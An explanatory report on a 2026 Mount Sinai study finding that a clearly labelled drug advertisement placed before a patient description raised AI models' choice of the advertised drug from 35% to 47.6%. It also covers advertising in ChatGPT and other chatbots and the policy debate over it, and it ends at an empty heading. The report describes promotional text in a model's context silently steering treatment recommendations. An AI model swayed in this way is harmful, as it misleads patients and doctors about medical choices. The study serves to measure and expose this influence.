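# Drug advertising and AI treatment recommendations: the Mount Sinai study of November 2026

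## Background: drug advertising, chatbots and health questions

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot answer questions in ordinary language, and many people ask them about illnesses and medicines. Some of the companies that run them also sell advertising beside the answers. On 11 November 2026 the medical journal *The Lancet Digital Health* published an experiment on how drug advertisements affect the treatments AI models recommend. A team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, gave models short descriptions of patients and asked them to choose a treatment. Shryock (2026) reported in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers when a clearly labelled advertisement came before the description, compared with 35% without it.

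### How a language model answers from its context

The part of a chatbot that composes the answer is a language model, an AI system that writes text by predicting what follows the text already in front of it. It works in small steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the whole sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

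P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The program picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this several hundred times to produce an answer of a few hundred words.

"All the tokens so far" includes much more than the user's question. The company running the chatbot usually puts its own instructions first, and it may add earlier messages, search results or a document the user has uploaded. Together, these make up the model's context. Developers mark where each part begins and ends and train models to treat the parts differently, but the training doesn't guarantee that they always will. Every token in the context enters the calculation, so any of them can raise or lower the probability of a given answer. The word "sponsored" at the head of a paragraph is also just text, and a model may or may not have learned in training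 to discount what follows it.

A stray paragraph can greatly change how often a model picks one suitable treatment over another, but it has little effect on how often the model picks a drug it would rarely have picked anyway. In an invented example, a model picks drug A for a certain patient 30% of the time, so the odds of A are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. If added text doubles those odds to 0.86, the model picks A 46% of the time. For a drug that the model would have picked only 1% of the time, the same doubling gives about 2%.

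Added text can also improve answers. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another Mount Sinai-led experiment, published in September 2026. Researchers gave 20 models prepared clinical instructions with and without a brief, general reminder about safety, which contained no evidence about any patient. With the reminder, potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

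Marketing can also influence a chatbot's answers through training. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where well-promoted brands appear more often than obscure ones. In October 2026, *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) described a study in *Nature Health* whose senior author is Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University. In the study, five leading models strongly favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe, and in a simulation they would have substantially raised the cost of the medicines. This kind of bias exists before anyone buys an advertisement in a chatbot. The Mount Sinai team tested a more direct route by placing the advertisement in the context just before the patient's description.

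### Direct-to-consumer drug advertising

Direct-to-consumer advertising promotes prescription drugs to the public rather than to doctors. Americans know it mostly from television. In an ad for Jardiance, for example, people with type 2 diabetes sing and dance around their office, and viewers are told to ask their doctor about the drug. KFF Health News reported in *With TV Drug Ads* (2024) that the United States and New Zealand were the only countries where such advertising was legal. The European Union bans it, and objected when an Instagram post by Lady Gaga promoting a migraine drug was visible in Europe. American drug advertising took its present form in 1997, when the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, let manufacturers advertise on television if they accurately described benefits and risks.

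Drug manufacturers spent more than $1 billion a month on advertising in the years leading up to 2024, according to KFF Health News. Other totals can be much lower or higher, depending on whether they count television alone, all consumer media, or promotion to doctors as well, so a figure is of little use without a year and a definition. In 2023, three of the five biggest spenders on television advertising in the United States were drug companies.

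Promotion to doctors takes other forms, such as visits from sales representatives, free samples, advertisements in medical journals and sponsored meetings. Doctors can act on it directly by writing a prescription, and they have the training to check its claims against the evidence. Patients have to persuade a doctor first, and they are less equipped to judge the claims they see. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* that regulators designed official drug information for health professionals, and cite an estimate that as many as 77 million American adults would have trouble with a task like following a drug label. Patients often overestimate the benefits of medicines and underestimate the harms. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor communication, in which marketing is one of several layers between the trial data and the patient.

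The drugs advertised most heavily to the public are not necessarily the best ones. A 2023 study by Michael DiStefano of the University of Colorado, cited by KFF Health News, found that companies tended to spend more on advertising to patients than to doctors for the top-selling drugs with the least added benefit. Advertised drugs accounted for more than half of drug spending by Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2018. The Medicare figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies have good reason to advertise drugs that already sell well.

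Regulators require a manufacturer to show that a new drug works but, as Wang and colleagues note, have never required a head-to-head trial against the treatments already in use. For many pairs of drugs, nobody has direct evidence of which is better, so a doctor, patient or language model choosing between them has to rely on other information, which can include promotion.

### How many people ask chatbots about health

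More than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to OpenAI. The journal *eClinicalMedicine* repeated the figure in a March 2026 editorial, and the health-information network HIFA published extracts as *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). The figure covers both wellness and medicine, so it will include people asking about sleep or protein along with those asking which blood-pressure drug to take. It does not cover other companies' chatbots. The journal's editors attributed this use to overstretched health systems and the convenience of getting an answer at any hour.

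OpenAI has encouraged this use. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which gives personal guidance based on a person's medical records and data from wellness apps. The editors of *eClinicalMedicine* were critical of the tool, citing an independent evaluation in which it advised less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergency scenarios. Models have improved a good deal since that test, so the percentage may well be out of date.

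Chatbot users, like television viewers, still need a doctor's signature to get a prescription drug. Patients who ask their doctor about a drug they saw advertised on television can tell that they saw an advertisement, but a chatbot's answer reads as advice fitted to the person who asked. If an advertisement has affected that answer, the patient and the doctor may both have no reason to suspect it.

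### How advertising came to ChatGPT

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test advertisements in the United States on the free version and on Go, a cheaper subscription at $8 a month, but not on more expensive plans. The advertisements would appear at the bottom of answers, labelled and separate from them, and OpenAI promised that they would not influence the answers. They would also not appear near sensitive or regulated topics, including health, mental health and politics. OpenAI presented the move as a way to pay for wider access, while Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described it as an effort to find more varied sources of revenue before a possible stock-market listing.

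OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February, for logged-in adults. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with advertisements. For example, someone looking for recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Users of the free version could turn advertisements off in return for fewer messages a day.

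In late March OpenAI said that advertising pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand would follow within weeks, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later it announced an expansion to 31 European countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). At the end of August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it reported that advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch.

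On 21 October OpenAI expanded ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries, bringing the total to 89 by its count. Over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by then, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave the total as 83, up from 63 in September, but this is probably a mistake, since 63 and 26 make 89. The same article put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000, which would mean a fivefold rise in about two months.

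The 1.2 billion figure includes all of ChatGPT's weekly users. Fewer people see advertisements, because OpenAI does not show them to subscribers on the more expensive plans or to users it believes are under 18. If the law is still as KFF Health News described it in 2024, only two of the 89 countries, the United States and New Zealand, allow prescription drug advertisements aimed at the public.

Health-related companies already advertise in ChatGPT, despite limits on where their advertisements may appear. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited results from WeightWatchers and the wellness brand Dose when it introduced a picture format in October. WeightWatchers had paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than it did on average through paid search.

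### Other chatbots with advertisements

Other chatbots carried advertisements before ChatGPT did. Microsoft has supported them in Copilot since September 2023, when it was called Bing Chat, and Google began testing them in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, in May 2025, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Copilot, like ChatGPT, places the advertisement below the answer, but it adds a message above the advertisement written for the individual user, according to Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026) noted in January that Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, also carries advertisements.

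Google expanded advertising in AI Mode in late October 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, listed ten new countries, including India, Australia, Canada and Nigeria, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom due before the end of the year. Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google also began showing sponsored results during follow-up questions in the United States. This matters for health conversations, which often start with a symptom and turn to treatment only later.

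The Gemini app, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI and the search service Perplexity had no advertisements as of 23 October, according to Lapis (2026), a marketing vendor. Anthropic has made this a selling point, with a campaign in early 2026 saying that advertisements were coming to AI but not to Claude. Perplexity started selling advertisements in November 2024 but later stopped. Meta keeps them out of its chatbot's answers but uses what people tell the chatbot to choose the advertisements they see elsewhere on its platforms, as The Media Leader reported in February, and it had not ruled out going further.

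The Gemini app may not stay on that list for long. In early December, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was looking for an engineering director to develop advertising in the app. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported on 7 December that the listing describes plans to use several messages in a conversation, not just the latest one, to work out what a person might buy. Google later made the job title less explicit but did not change the description of the work.

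## What the study did and found

Mahmud Omar, a physician and researcher, is the first author of the Mount Sinai paper. The senior author is Girish Nadkarni, who chairs Mount Sinai's department of artificial intelligence and human health and is chief AI officer of its hospital system. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026), their team wanted to know whether drug advertising could change the treatments that models recommend. Doctors and patients were already consulting chatbots on medical questions.

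Shryock describes Omar as a lecturer at the Icahn School of Medicine, while Deutsches Ärzteblatt places him at Harvard Medical School. Both may be right, since Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, describes the team as coming from Harvard and Mount Sinai.

### The design

Physicians wrote 33 clinical cases, each a short description of a patient followed by a question about treatment. In the main experiment the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient.

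The team gave the cases to 12 models from Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. It used the versions available in February 2026, the month ChatGPT's first advertisements appeared. The models included recent ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and older ones, such as GPT-4.1.

Each case came in two versions, one with the case alone and one with an advertisement for one of the drugs immediately before it. The advertisement was clearly labeled as paid for, and the models could have answered the medical question without it. Jeannot adds that it described the product without asking the model to recommend it. This matters because developers train models to follow instructions. If the text had said "recommend this drug", a rise in recommendations might have shown only that the models followed that instruction.

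Shryock calls the advertisements real, as does Хусаинов (2026) in *Реклама лекарства перед вопросом сдвигала выбор препарата у 12 чат-ботов*. But Хусаинов also writes that the team prepared the cases and advertisements specially for the experiment. Perhaps the researchers adapted existing promotional text to fit the format.

The team recorded which treatment the model chose in each answer and whether clinical guidance supported that choice. It also collected a smaller set of answers in which the models explained their choices freely, to see whether they mentioned the advertisement or repeated its claims.

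The team analysed 258,559 answers from 12 models on 33 cases. An even split across the 396 pairings of model and case would give about 650 answers per pairing, including both versions and any side experiments.

### Why the difference is the advertisement's effect

The two versions of a case differed only in whether they included the advertisement. The patient, the treatment options and the model were the same, so if a model chose a drug more often in the version with the advertisement, the patient's age or the wording of the options can't be the reason.

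The team could give the same model the same case many times without one answer affecting the next, because a language model that starts a new conversation has only the text in its context to go on. Researchers who study human doctors can rarely make such a clean comparison, since a doctor who reads the same case twice will remember it. They can instead compare doctors who meet sales representatives with doctors who don't, but those two groups may differ in other ways, such as the patients they treat or how keen they are on new drugs.

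The repetition is necessary because the program that runs a model picks each token partly at random, so a model can give different answers to identical text. A single answer with the advertisement and a single one without it might differ by luck. Over many answers the luck averages out, and what remains is the shift:

shift = share choosing the drug with the advertisement − share choosing it without

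As an invented example, suppose a model picks a drug in 120 of 300 answers without the advertisement (40%) and in 165 of 300 with it (55%). The shift for that pairing is 15 percentage points. The overall result is the average shift across all pairings.

This comparison measures the effect of the advertisement as a whole. The advertisement named a drug, listed its benefits and appeared just before the model answered, and any of these could have changed the model's choice. Researchers could separate them by putting a neutral paragraph about the same drug, perhaps from its official label, in the same place. If that produced the same shift, the cause would be the mention of the drug and not the sales language. An advertisement for an unrelated product would test whether any extra text changes the answer. The earlier Mount Sinai-led experiment is a reason to take these possibilities seriously,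 because a general safety reminder improved models' choices without promoting anything. The distinction hardly matters to an advertiser, who pays for the name, the claims and the position together.

### The main result

Jeannot gives the shift from 35% to 47.6% as 12.7 points rather than 12.6 because of rounding. For example, shares of 34.96% and 47.64% would round to 35% and 47.6% but differ by 12.68 points.

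With advertisements, models chose the advertised drug in nearly 48 of every 100 answers, up from 35. That is about one extra choice for every eight answers, or a 36% increase over the baseline (12.6 divided by 35). A newspaper could accurately report either that advertisements changed one answer in eight or that they made models over a third more likely to choose the advertised drug, but the second sounds much worse.

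Without the advertisement, 65 answers in 100 went to one of the other three drugs, and these are the answers an advertiser could hope to win. The advertisement shifted about 13 of them, or one in five, to the advertised drug, leaving 52. These are net figures, so they don't show whether any answers moved away from the advertised drug.

The advertisement raised the advertised drug's overall odds of being recommended from 0.54 (35 to 65) to 0.91 (47.6 to 52.4), multiplying them by about 1.7. The multiplier may well be larger within a typical pairing, because pooling pairings with very different baselines pulls the overall figure towards 1.

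If the team had advertised each of the four drugs equally often, the baseline would have been 25% whatever the models preferred, because the four shares in each case must add up to 100%. The actual baseline of 35% suggests that the team mostly advertised drugs that the models already chose fairly often. Added text can also increase recommendations most for these drugs, so the result can't be generalized to drugs that a model would almost never choose. The team found no clear increase in recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs.

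The average also combines very different results from the companies' models. Some models shifted by more than 20 points, while others showed no clear shift.

### From never to always

In four instances, the advertised drug went from 0% of answers to 100%. Reports differ on what these instances were. Shryock refers to "four cases", Хусаинов to four scenarios, and Jeannot to four combinations. Jeannot's example is dapagliflozin for heart failure, which two models went from never choosing to always choosing.

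The two readings have very different consequences. If four of the 33 cases had reversed completely in all 12 models, those cases alone would have raised the overall average by 4/33, or 12.1 points. That is nearly the whole of the 12.7-point shift, and it would mean that advertisements did almost nothing in the other 29 cases. If the four instances were pairings of one model with one case, they would account for 4 of 396 pairings and only about 1 point of the average. The remaining 392 pairings would still have an average shift of nearly 12 points. (Both calculations give every pairing equal weight.)

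Other results make it almost certain that the four instances are pairings, as in the second reading. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear shift overall. If four whole cases had reversed in those models too, each model would have shifted by about 12 points, unless other cases moved just as far in the opposite direction. The dapagliflozin example also involves two models, not all 12. "Four cases" in the other reports therefore probably means four occasions. Two of the pairings share the heart failure case, so the four reversals come from at most three different patients.

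Dapagliflozin, sold in the United States as Farxiga, began as a diabetes drug. It is in the same class as Jardiance, the drug in the singing and dancing television advertisement. Guidelines now recommend this class for most patients with heart failure, usually alongside other medicines, so the two models had switched to a well-established treatment. Allowing only one answer also forced the models to rank the drugs, which a cardiologist often doesn't need to do because many of these patients take several at once.

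A complete reversal looks like the work of an enormous push, but a small one can be enough. Developers can adjust how much randomness goes into picking each token, with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the program follows the model's probabilities exactly. At lower settings it increasingly favours the likeliest token, and at 0 it always takes it. For a choice between two options that each take one token, the rule is:

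odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives drug A a probability of 40% and drug B 60%, and an advertisement for A doubles A's odds. At a temperature of 1, A rises from 40% of answers to 57%. At a temperature of 0.1, the same advertisement raises it from 2% to 95%, and at 0, from 0% to 100%. The model was close to undecided before the advertisement, but the low temperature hid this by making it choose the more probable drug almost every time. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can behave similarly at ordinary temperatures, because each sentence in favour of one drug makes another more likely.

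Alternatively, the advertisement may have overturned a firm preference. To raise a drug's probability of being chosen from under 1% to over 99% at a temperature of 1, it would have to multiply the odds by about 10,000. Telling a near tie from a firm preference would require the temperature and the probabilities behind each choice, not just the change from 0% to 100%. The difference doesn't matter to a patient who asks the question once, because the advertisement determined the answer in either case.

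### A quarter of a million answers from 33 cases

The number of answers makes the study sound larger than it is. Asking the same model about the same patient another thousand times gives a more exact figure for that model and that patient, but no information about the next patient. Two sources of uncertainty affect the average shift, and they shrink for different reasons:

(standard error)² ≈ (spread between cases)² / number of cases + (random variation between answers)² / number of answers

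Chance variation between answers adds little uncertainty here. If half of the 258,559 answers came with an advertisement and half without, it would leave a margin of only about 0.4 points either side of the result. The uncertainty from the choice of cases depends on how much the shift varies between them. If the standard deviation across cases were 20 points, an invented figure, the margin with 33 cases would be about 7 points either side, so the average shift for cases of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 20 points. Doubling the number of answers would barely change that range, and the team would need about four times as many cases to halve it.

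Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes the 33 cases are a random sample of the questions that matter. Physicians wrote the cases, and patients write differently. A patient may leave out a test result that would settle the choice of treatment, or may already have a drug in mind.

The 12 models come from only three companies, and models from the same company tend to share training data and methods, so their results are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests would be.

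The study provides strong evidence that drug advertisements can influence AI treatment recommendations, which is all that the headline of Mount Sinai's release, *Drug Ads Can Influence AI Treatment Recommendations, Study Finds* (2026), claims. With hundreds of answers for a typical pairing, luck can't explain a change from 0% to 100%, or the overall shift of 12.7 points in these cases. The size of the influence on everyday health questions is much harder to estimate from 33 cases.

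### Limits of the experiment

The researchers simulated advertising in a chatbot by inserting one advertisement directly into the text that the model read. Commercial chatbots may show advertisements in other ways, as Хусаинов notes. An advertisement that never enters the model's context can't have the effect that the team measured. Real users may also see several advertisements. Advertisements for two competing drugs might partly cancel each other out, while repeated advertisements for one drug might have a larger effect than one.

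Each conversation contained a single question. In practice, people often ask a chatbot about alternatives or why it recommended one drug. The second answer might correct the first, or it might be worse, because the first recommendation becomes part of the context for later answers.

Choosing from four drugs is artificial too, although it makes the answers easy to count. A chatbot answering an ordinary question can name several treatments, explain the differences and suggest seeing a doctor. In such an answer, an advertisement might change only the order of the treatments or how favorably the chatbot describes one, which would be harder to measure and perhaps less harmful.

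The team did not test specialised medical tools. Some of these look up guidelines or journal articles before they answer, and the retrieved evidence might outweigh an advertisement, though that is a guess. The results also apply only to the versions tested. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since February, and advertisements could have a stronger or weaker effect on them.

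The study involved no patients and did not look at prescriptions, costs or health outcomes. Of 1,000 people who each ask a model a question like those in the study, about 127 more would get the advertised drug as their answer. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tenth of those 127 raised it with a doctor, and the doctor agreed half the time. About six would then end up with a different prescription. The true rates could be much higher or lower, but ChatGPT has so many users that even a small fraction could amount to a lot of prescriptions.

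### What the lead authors conclude

Omar concludes that an advertisement can change which reasonable treatment a model recommends while the answer still looks medically sound, so researchers, patients and doctors could easily miss the change. Nadkarni concludes that people need to be able to tell clinical guidance from commercial influence and to know when advertising is part of the exchange.

According to Shryock, the Mount Sinai team recommends that AI developers and health systems disclose advertising, keep it separate from clinical advice, and test their own products with and without promotional content. The test requires little more than a fixed set of cases and enough computing time to run each one repeatedly both ways. A company could run it on its finished chatbot, with advertisements placed where customers see them. That would show whether advertisements affect the finished product's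 recommendations, which the Mount Sinai team could not determine because it worked from outside the companies and inserted the promotional text itself. The team plans to extend its work with real-world clinical cases.

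## Three views on advertising in AI health advice

People were arguing about advertising in chatbots months before the Mount Sinai paper appeared. Some want no ads near health advice. OpenAI and others who sell ads say they can pay for free access without changing what a chatbot recommends. A third group, which includes the Mount Sinai team, wants companies to measure commercial influence, disclose it and accept limits on it, but does not ask for a ban. Several of the people making these arguments have money at stake.

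### Keep advertising out of health advice

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published on 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI began its test, rejects advertising most broadly. The company promised that Claude's conversations would have no sponsored links beside them, and that its answers would not be influenced by advertisers or include paid product placements that users had not asked for. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and earns its revenue from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less revenue by refusing advertisements than a company with far more free users would.

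Anthropic's reasons start with how people use chatbots. Search engine users have learned to look out for sponsored results. In a conversation, people reveal more about themselves, often on sensitive subjects. Anthropic gives the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore possible causes, such as stress, habits and surroundings. One that earns money from advertising would also have to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. The two aims will often agree, but when they don't, the user may be unable to tell which one shaped the answer.

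This objection doesn't apply if advertisements never affect the answer, but Anthropic also opposes advertisements that are kept separate from it. They give a company a reason to keep people talking and coming back, whereas the most useful answer may be a short one that ends the conversation. Anthropic also expects the boundary between advertisements and answers to move once advertising becomes part of a company's revenue targets. Because developers don't yet fully understand how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, Anthropic thinks advertising incentives could have unpredictable results.

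These are predictions about how companies will behave over several years, and the Mount Sinai experiment can't confirm them. It tested text placed in a model's context, while the pressure Anthropic describes would affect decisions about training and product design. Anthropic cites the history of other products that carry advertising but gives no examples.

The company also accepts that opt-in advertising might avoid some of these problems and that other companies could reasonably choose differently. It promises to explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the decision. The statement was still on its website in October.

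Public Citizen, a consumer group that sells neither chatbots nor drugs, has objected to direct-to-consumer drug advertising in any medium since 1998. In July 2026 it petitioned the Food and Drug Administration for a ban. It argues that the advertising is inherently harmful because companies design it to persuade. It cites a study of 97 drug advertisements, in which only a quarter quantified the benefits and none quantified the risks.

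Defenders of drug advertising reply that patients can't get a prescription drug unless a doctor agrees. Public Citizen answers that doctors often give in. In a 2020 evidence review, doctors granted 39% to 77% of requests for a specific drug, though they considered nearly half of those prescriptions potentially inappropriate. In a survey of 1,744 American adults, also published in 2020, 23% said they were likely to change doctors if they didn't get the brand they asked for.

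The best evidence Public Citizen cites on this point is a 2005 experiment. Actors visited doctors with the symptoms of either major depression or adjustment disorder, a usually milder reaction to a stressful event. Some mentioned an advertisement and asked for a particular brand, some asked for a medicine that might help, and some asked for nothing. The actors who asked were more likely to get a diagnosis and an antidepressant. Differences in how ill they were can't explain this, since they were acting. Such differences are harder to rule out in a 2003 study, in which patients who requested an advertised drug were almost 17 times as likely to receive a prescription, because people who ask for a drug often have the condition it treats. But the actors who asked for medicine without naming a brand also got more prescriptions, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the effect of asking than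 for the effect of advertising.

A chatbot's recommendation could well prompt the same kind of request, perhaps a more confident one, but this is an inference. Public Citizen concedes that there aren't yet adequate data on how digital drug advertising affects visits to the doctor, and most of its evidence comes from older media.

Its main cautionary example is Vioxx, a painkiller approved in 1999. The manufacturer reportedly knew of a heart risk as early as 2000 but kept spending more than $100 million a year on advertising. By the time it withdrew the drug in 2004, doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients. Companies have the most reason to advertise a drug while it is new and has no generic competitors, which is also when doctors know the least about its long-term safety.

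Public Citizen doubts that regulators can police advertising in AI health advice. The FDA sees most advertisements only once they are running, and its drug-promotion office sent just 40 warning letters between 2017 and 2023, seven of them about sponsored posts on social media. Marketing that AI tailors to each person would be even harder to monitor, because an inspector might never see the version a patient saw.

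The same objection applies to tools for doctors. EBSCO, which sells a clinical reference tool called DynaMed by subscription, urges doctors to avoid any tool that shows drug advertisements. It cites the years when drug companies bought doctors lunch and paid for their continuing education, and a memo on marketing the antibiotic Terramycin that called doctors "easy prey". EBSCO doubts the common belief among doctors that their training protects them from such influence. The company would gain customers if doctors took its advice, but the history it describes is real.

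### Let advertising pay for free access

OpenAI set out five principles for advertising when it announced its plans in January 2026:

- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising in support of its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. Advertisements are always separate and clearly labelled.
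- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for advertising. OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid advertisements, including a paid plan without them.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

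The last principle addresses Anthropic's point about keeping people talking, though it was published nearly three weeks before Anthropic made that point. The principle may become harder to keep. According to OpenAI, most campaigns were using bidding based on clicks or on results such as sales by the end of August, so the company's income now depends heavily on how many people act on the advertisements they see. OpenAI can raise that number without changing the answers, for instance by matching advertisements more closely to conversations.

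In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for free access to AI in reply to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials. AIChief reports that he called Anthropic dishonest and accused it of making an expensive product mainly for "rich people". He wrote that everyone deserves to use AI because "access creates agency", and that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than there were Claude users in the United States. Claude also has a free version, so the companies differ less in principle than he implied.

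The argument is serious for health advice. Many people who can't spare $8 a month for a subscription probably also struggle to see a doctor. If free chatbots became worse or disappeared, some of these people would use search engines, which also carry ads, and others would get no advice at all.

It is less clear how much access advertising has paid for so far. In August, OpenAI reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, which is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, compared with $96 for a year of Go. The average was higher for people who saw the advertisements, since many users lived in countries that did not have them yet. Revenue was also growing fast. Even so, other income probably covered most of the cost of the free service.

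OpenAI also points to its users' continued trust. In March, it said that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. In August, it said its measures of trust and relevance remained strong. It gave no figures for trust either time. These measures can't show that the answers are independent of advertising, because trust would also hold steady if advertising were affecting the answers and nobody had noticed.

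OpenAI began close to its critics' position on health by barring advertisements near health topics. But this rule is not one of the five principles. OpenAI described it as applying "during our test" and said that it would expand as safeguards matured. Its August progress report repeats the promises on labels, separation and privacy but doesn't mention health, although the omission doesn't mean the company has dropped the rule.

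The rule works only if software can recognise a health conversation. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a chatbot can reliably pick out sensitive topics among the billions of personal questions it receives. Anthropic's example of poor sleep shows the difficulty. The cause might be a noisy street or depression, and the person asking may not know which. A mattress advertisement would be harmless in the first case but a distraction in the second.

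OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions from the medical literature, is free for doctors because advertisers pay for it. Many competing tools are sold by subscription, often to hospitals for their staff. A doctor in a small practice may have no subscription, and free access could matter a great deal to their patients. Looking up the evidence with a drug advertisement on the screen may well be better than not looking it up.

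The strength of this argument depends on what the doctor would otherwise use, which might be a free guideline with no advertisements. OpenEvidence also has a financial interest in the argument, since advertising keeps its product free. Doctors are an especially valuable audience because they write prescriptions, so a tool with far fewer users than ChatGPT can still attract drug companies' money.

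### Measure, disclose and police the influence

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, treat commercial influence on AI as inevitable, given how search engines and social media came to make their money. They want governments to regulate it, companies to make it transparent and researchers to build tests for it. Bao works at Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI services.

Wu and Bao distinguish static advertisements, which appear beside an answer without changing it, from generative ones, where the model writes its answer partly from sponsored material. The Mount Sinai experiment resembles the generative kind. One of Wu and Bao's examples is medicine, where someone who describes their symptoms expects a list of remedies, so a sponsored product on the list would not look out of place.

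Wu and Bao put some of their requirements into formulas. One of them limits how much advertising may reduce the quality of an answer:

U(answer with advertising) ≥ α × U(answer without advertising)

U is a score for usefulness, and α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If α is 0.95, an answer with advertising must keep at least 95% of its usefulness. The Mount Sinai results show a gap in this rule. If U measures whether clinical guidance supports the recommended treatment, a model that switches from one supported treatment to an advertised one that is also supported gets the same score, so it passes even when α is 1. The Mount Sinai comparison detects the switch because it records which drug the model chose.

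Wu and Bao also want a record of which sources contributed to each token of the answer, so that an auditor could trace a recommendation to a sponsor. This could expose the switch, but it would be hard to build because everything in the context enters the calculation of every token.

The Mount Sinai team's three recommendations, on testing, disclosure and separation, are simpler. Shryock reports that the team wants companies to disclose when they present advertising to the AI system itself, whereas the "sponsored" label on a ChatGPT advertisement marks only what is on the user's screen. An advertisement could reach the user without reaching the model, or the reverse.

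The recommendations also support one another, because a clear shift in the test would mean that the separation had failed somewhere.

The test would not detect a preference for a product that a model learned in training, because removing the advertisement would not change the model's answers. Companies use people's reactions to past answers to train later models, and Wu and Bao warn that a model could learn a lasting preference of this kind if some of those answers contained sponsored material. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights similarly complains that users can't check for such a preference without access to a company's training data. An outside auditor might find it by comparing the model's recommendations with clinical guidance, or with those of a version trained without the sponsored answers.

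The Mount Sinai researchers have little obvious commercial interest in the outcome. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* reports that they declared no conflicts of interest and that the study received no funding. Shryock, however, says that grants from the US National Institutes of Health and one of its centres partly supported the paper. Perhaps the grants covered general research costs and were not awarded for this study. Nadkarni's hospital system might buy medical AI, which gives him a practical reason to want it tested.

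Nina Singh, a doctor, and Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, wrote about tools for clinicians in a June 2026 Viewpoint, a short opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that targeted advertisements can influence doctors, especially when doctors see them often and next to related clinical questions. Subscriptions would reduce the risk, but Singh and Mello acknowledge that advertising lets doctors use these tools even if their institutions don't subscribe. They therefore ask for advertisements to be clearly separated from clinical answers and transparently labelled, with strict limits on targeting by what a doctor has just asked and continuing oversight by health systems and professional organisations.

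The limit on targeting would probably cost companies the most. Medical journals have a similar standard. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, quoted by EBSCO, says best practice prohibits selling advertisements meant to run beside editorial content on the same product. Under the same rule, a doctor who asked an AI tool about a heart failure drug would not see an advertisement for it beside the answer. The rule would also prohibit advertisements like those in the Mount Sinai experiment, which promoted one of the drugs the model had to choose from. But matching advertisements to the question is much of what advertisers pay for, so a strict limit would reduce the revenue meant to fund free access.

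Oversight by health systems also has a practical weakness, because a hospital can set conditions for a tool it buys but has much less power over a free one that its doctors sign up for themselves.

### Where the views part

The disagreement turns on five questions of fact and law:

- Do commercial chatbots keep advertising out of the context of the model that writes the answer?
- Why did advertisements shift some models' choices by more than 20 points and have no clear effect on others?
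- Does it harm patients, or anyone else, if an advertisement moves a recommendation from one acceptable option to another?
- Do patients and doctors notice the influence, and does a label help them allow for it?
- Do the existing rules on drug advertising apply to an answer written by a chatbot?

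## Does advertising reach the model that writes the answer?

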